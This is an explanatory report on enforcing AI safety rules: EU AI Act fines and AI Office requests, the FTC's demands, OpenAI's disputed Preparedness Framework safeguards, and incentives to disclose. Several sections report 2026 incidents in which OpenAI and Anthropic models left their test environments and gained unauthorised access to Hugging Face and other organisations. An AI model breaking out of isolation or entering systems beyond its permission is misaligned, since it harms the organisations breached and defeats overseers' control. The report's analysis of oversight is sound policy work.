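Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. With a turnover of €4 billion, Corvane could be fined up to €120 million. For any developer with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed €15 million is the higher limit, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its annual turnover.

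### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a partner at a firm that represents model developers in the EU. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but he found them less simple than the title suggests.

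Not every developer received a request. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with some of them. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but didn't name them. The AI Office also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

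Virkkunen added on 9 October that the security questions covered whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Mätzler and Euractiv describe most of the other topics. The right-hand column below shows what Corvane might send in reply.

| Subject | Records Corvane should already have |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models and systemic risk apply | A dated calculation of the computing power used in training |
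| Documentation and representation | Technical documentation, and the appointment of an EU representative if Corvane is based elsewhere |
| The code of practice | A signature, or an explanation of how Corvane meets each chapter another way |
| Theft of the model, by people or by AI | Access logs, security tests and a description of physical protection |
| Isolation of models under test | The design of the test environment and the results of attempts to break out |
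| Outside evaluators | Which versions they tested, what access they had, and what Corvane did about each recommendation |
| Monitoring after release | The monitoring plan, recent findings and resulting changes |
| Copyright | A policy and the published summary of training data |

As in an audit, Corvane could write a missing policy after the request arrived, but not a missing test log.

The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Corvane's lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible for its contents under Article 91. Guarded wording is therefore riskier here than in a public report. If a developer estimated a risk factor at 1.97 and told the AI Office only that it was "less than two", the Commission could call the answer misleading.

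According to Euractiv, a developer that ignores a request first gets another one, and risks a fine if it ignores that as well.

The AI Office has few people to read the replies. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported in July that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The Commission wants 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the safety frameworks, argued that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

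It does have other sources of information. Employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a general-purpose model have their own channel for complaints. If Larkfield's supplier withholds information that the Act entitles Larkfield to, Larkfield can now complain to an authority that can demand it.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model did the same to three organisations.

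Both companies informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same disclosure.

The AI Office judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Nobody has published the documents or a list of what was missing, but the later questions give some idea. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety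 practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A detailed account of one incident doesn't show how many incidents there were. The company also chooses what to include in a voluntary account, and the Article 101 fines for incomplete or misleading information apply only to answers to a formal request.

News reports sometimes merge these questions with the August requests. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) both date the approach to the two companies about the incidents to October. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It has not found that either company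 broke the law.

### Whether the Act reaches inside a laboratory

Lawyers dispute whether the Commission has any power over these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* raised in October 2026. The Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and its definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Springlex, *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*). Euronews reports that both incidents happened during testing, before the models were on sale in the EU.

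Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act very clearly doesn't apply. He told Euronews that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this argument, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

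The comparison gives a reason to regulate such escapes, but it doesn't explain why this law would cover them. A model that breaks into a company's computers affects the market, but nobody has placed it on the market. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic both had other advanced models on the EU market at the time. The Commission could argue that both companies poorly managed the risks of developing their models, and cite the escapes as evidence. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg about a similar problem, a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

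That argument has a weakness, because Article 55 covers only models that meet the definition, and an unreleased model may not. If the Court of Justice accepts Scannell's reading, a developer could have its most serious accidents before release, when the AI Act would not yet apply. Legislators would then probably have to amend the exemption, which made sense for research that stayed in the laboratory.

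In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other civil society groups urged EU leaders to use the Commission's existing powers to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to check developers' statements about computing power and test results. The Commission has political reasons for caution, since President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a different law.

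### GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's own framework

The most discussed alleged breach in the United States concerns a commitment OpenAI made in its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under the framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleges that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on a later page that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

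OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods. But OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity.

OpenAI's reading could be what its staff intended, but it makes the safeguard very weak. If the safeguard depends on an ability that nobody can measure reliably, the company can keep concluding that the condition hasn't been met. Larkfield would have the same problem if it promised to withdraw its tool whenever recruiters "relied on it too much" but had no test for reliance. A careful framework would apply the safeguard until the company could show that the ability was absent.

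California's SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, had applied for about a month when the model came out. OpenAI may have broken the law if the disputed promise was in the framework it published for SB 53 and the Midas Project interprets that promise correctly. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports no action by the state and points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

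### How a promise becomes enforceable

Suppose Corvane decides not to release any model with strong hacking abilities until outside testers have attacked the model's safeguards, but then releases one without that test. The consequences depend mostly on where Corvane wrote the rule down.

| Where Corvane made the promise | What could follow |
| --- | --- |
| Internal memo | Nothing, unless the release breaks some other legal duty |
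| Voluntary public statement | A case for deceiving customers |
| Framework published under SB 53 | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Framework given to the AI Office under the code of practice | Questions about how Corvane manages systemic risk, and a fine of up to 3% of turnover if it has broken the Act |

Corvane's published framework also makes the case easier to prove, because California can compare the framework with the company's test records rather than argue about what a careful developer should have done.

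That comparison is easier when a company has published a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI published a limit of 50% on a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The score was clearly over the limit, so xAI could only dispute whether the limit applied. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so the company faced only criticism.

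### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can bring a case against an AI company without relying on a safety framework or an AI standard, because federal law has long prohibited unfair or deceptive business practices and doesn't exempt AI companies.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If Larkfield advertised its tool as "validated for nursing" after version 3.0 had failed its first validation, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the test report. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC could use the unfairness rule against a company that had made no promise, but it would have to prove the injury.

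By 30 September 2026 the FTC had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny lists. These demands aren't accusations, and the FTC hasn't announced any findings.

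This route avoids the dispute about laboratories, because the FTC can ask what a company told its customers about safety regardless of when the incident happened. But the route is meant to protect consumers, and the organisations that the models broke into may not have been customers. A first violation usually leads to an order to change the practice, with civil penalties if the company breaks the order.

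Private groups can sue too. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

### Whether it pays to disclose a gap early

Suppose Corvane discovers that it ran a risky test for four months without the isolation it had described to the AI Office. It expects a fine of €10 million if it reports the problem, and €80 million if it stays silent and someone finds out. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 12.5% (10 ÷ 80). The whistleblower tool raises that chance, since dozens of engineers may know about the test. A formal request also makes silence riskier, because Corvane would then have to admit the problem or give a false answer.

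The Act gives developers some reasons to come forward. The Commission has to consider how long an infringement lasted, and a developer that offers safeguards early may end the case with binding commitments. Virkkunen remarked that not all companies in close dialogue needed a formal request, so cooperation may also spare a developer that step.

The written rules on self-reporting are less favorable to model developers than to companies such as Larkfield. Article 99 requires national authorities to consider whether a company reported its own infringement, but Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, has no such requirement. The Commission could still reduce a fine for early disclosure, but Corvane can't count on it.

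The first cases might discourage disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic told officials about their incidents and now face possible investigations, while a developer that hid a similar incident would face none. The Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, is concerned that many incidents go unreported, according to Euronews. The Commission could encourage disclosure by announcing how much it will reduce fines for prompt and complete reports. Competition authorities already offer such reductions to members of price-fixing cartels.

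### Whether enforceable promises become smaller

Gallagher's main evidence that they do is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published just before SB 53 took effect. She says the framework is much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that the company complied.

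The timing fits her explanation well, but the detailed policy remained public, so Anthropic had moved its promises out of the state's reach without abandoning them. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause, but this is weaker evidence because that promise was in the voluntary policy and the company blamed competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had also created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can distort the measurements as well as the wording.

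The effect is a little surprising because California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is only $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, and a fine of 3% of that would be about $600 million. A $1 million penalty is too small to deter a profitable release, so companies are probably more worried about publicity and about giving evidence to people who sue them.

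SB 53's larger weakness is that much of what it enforces is the developer's own commitments, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less. The EU's rules require Corvane to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever its framework contains, so it can't remove that duty by cutting a paragraph. But the Commission would still have to prove that Corvane's safeguards were inadequate, which is much harder without a specific promise or an agreed standard.

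Gallagher proposes that someone other than the developers write the minimum requirements. In American accounting, an expert non-profit overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write the best standards into law. Both would leave the technical details to specialists. An expert body could set a few minimum requirements, such as outside testing of safeguards before release, and revise them every year. Developers could still promise more than the minimum, but they could no longer reduce their legal risk by promising almost nothing.
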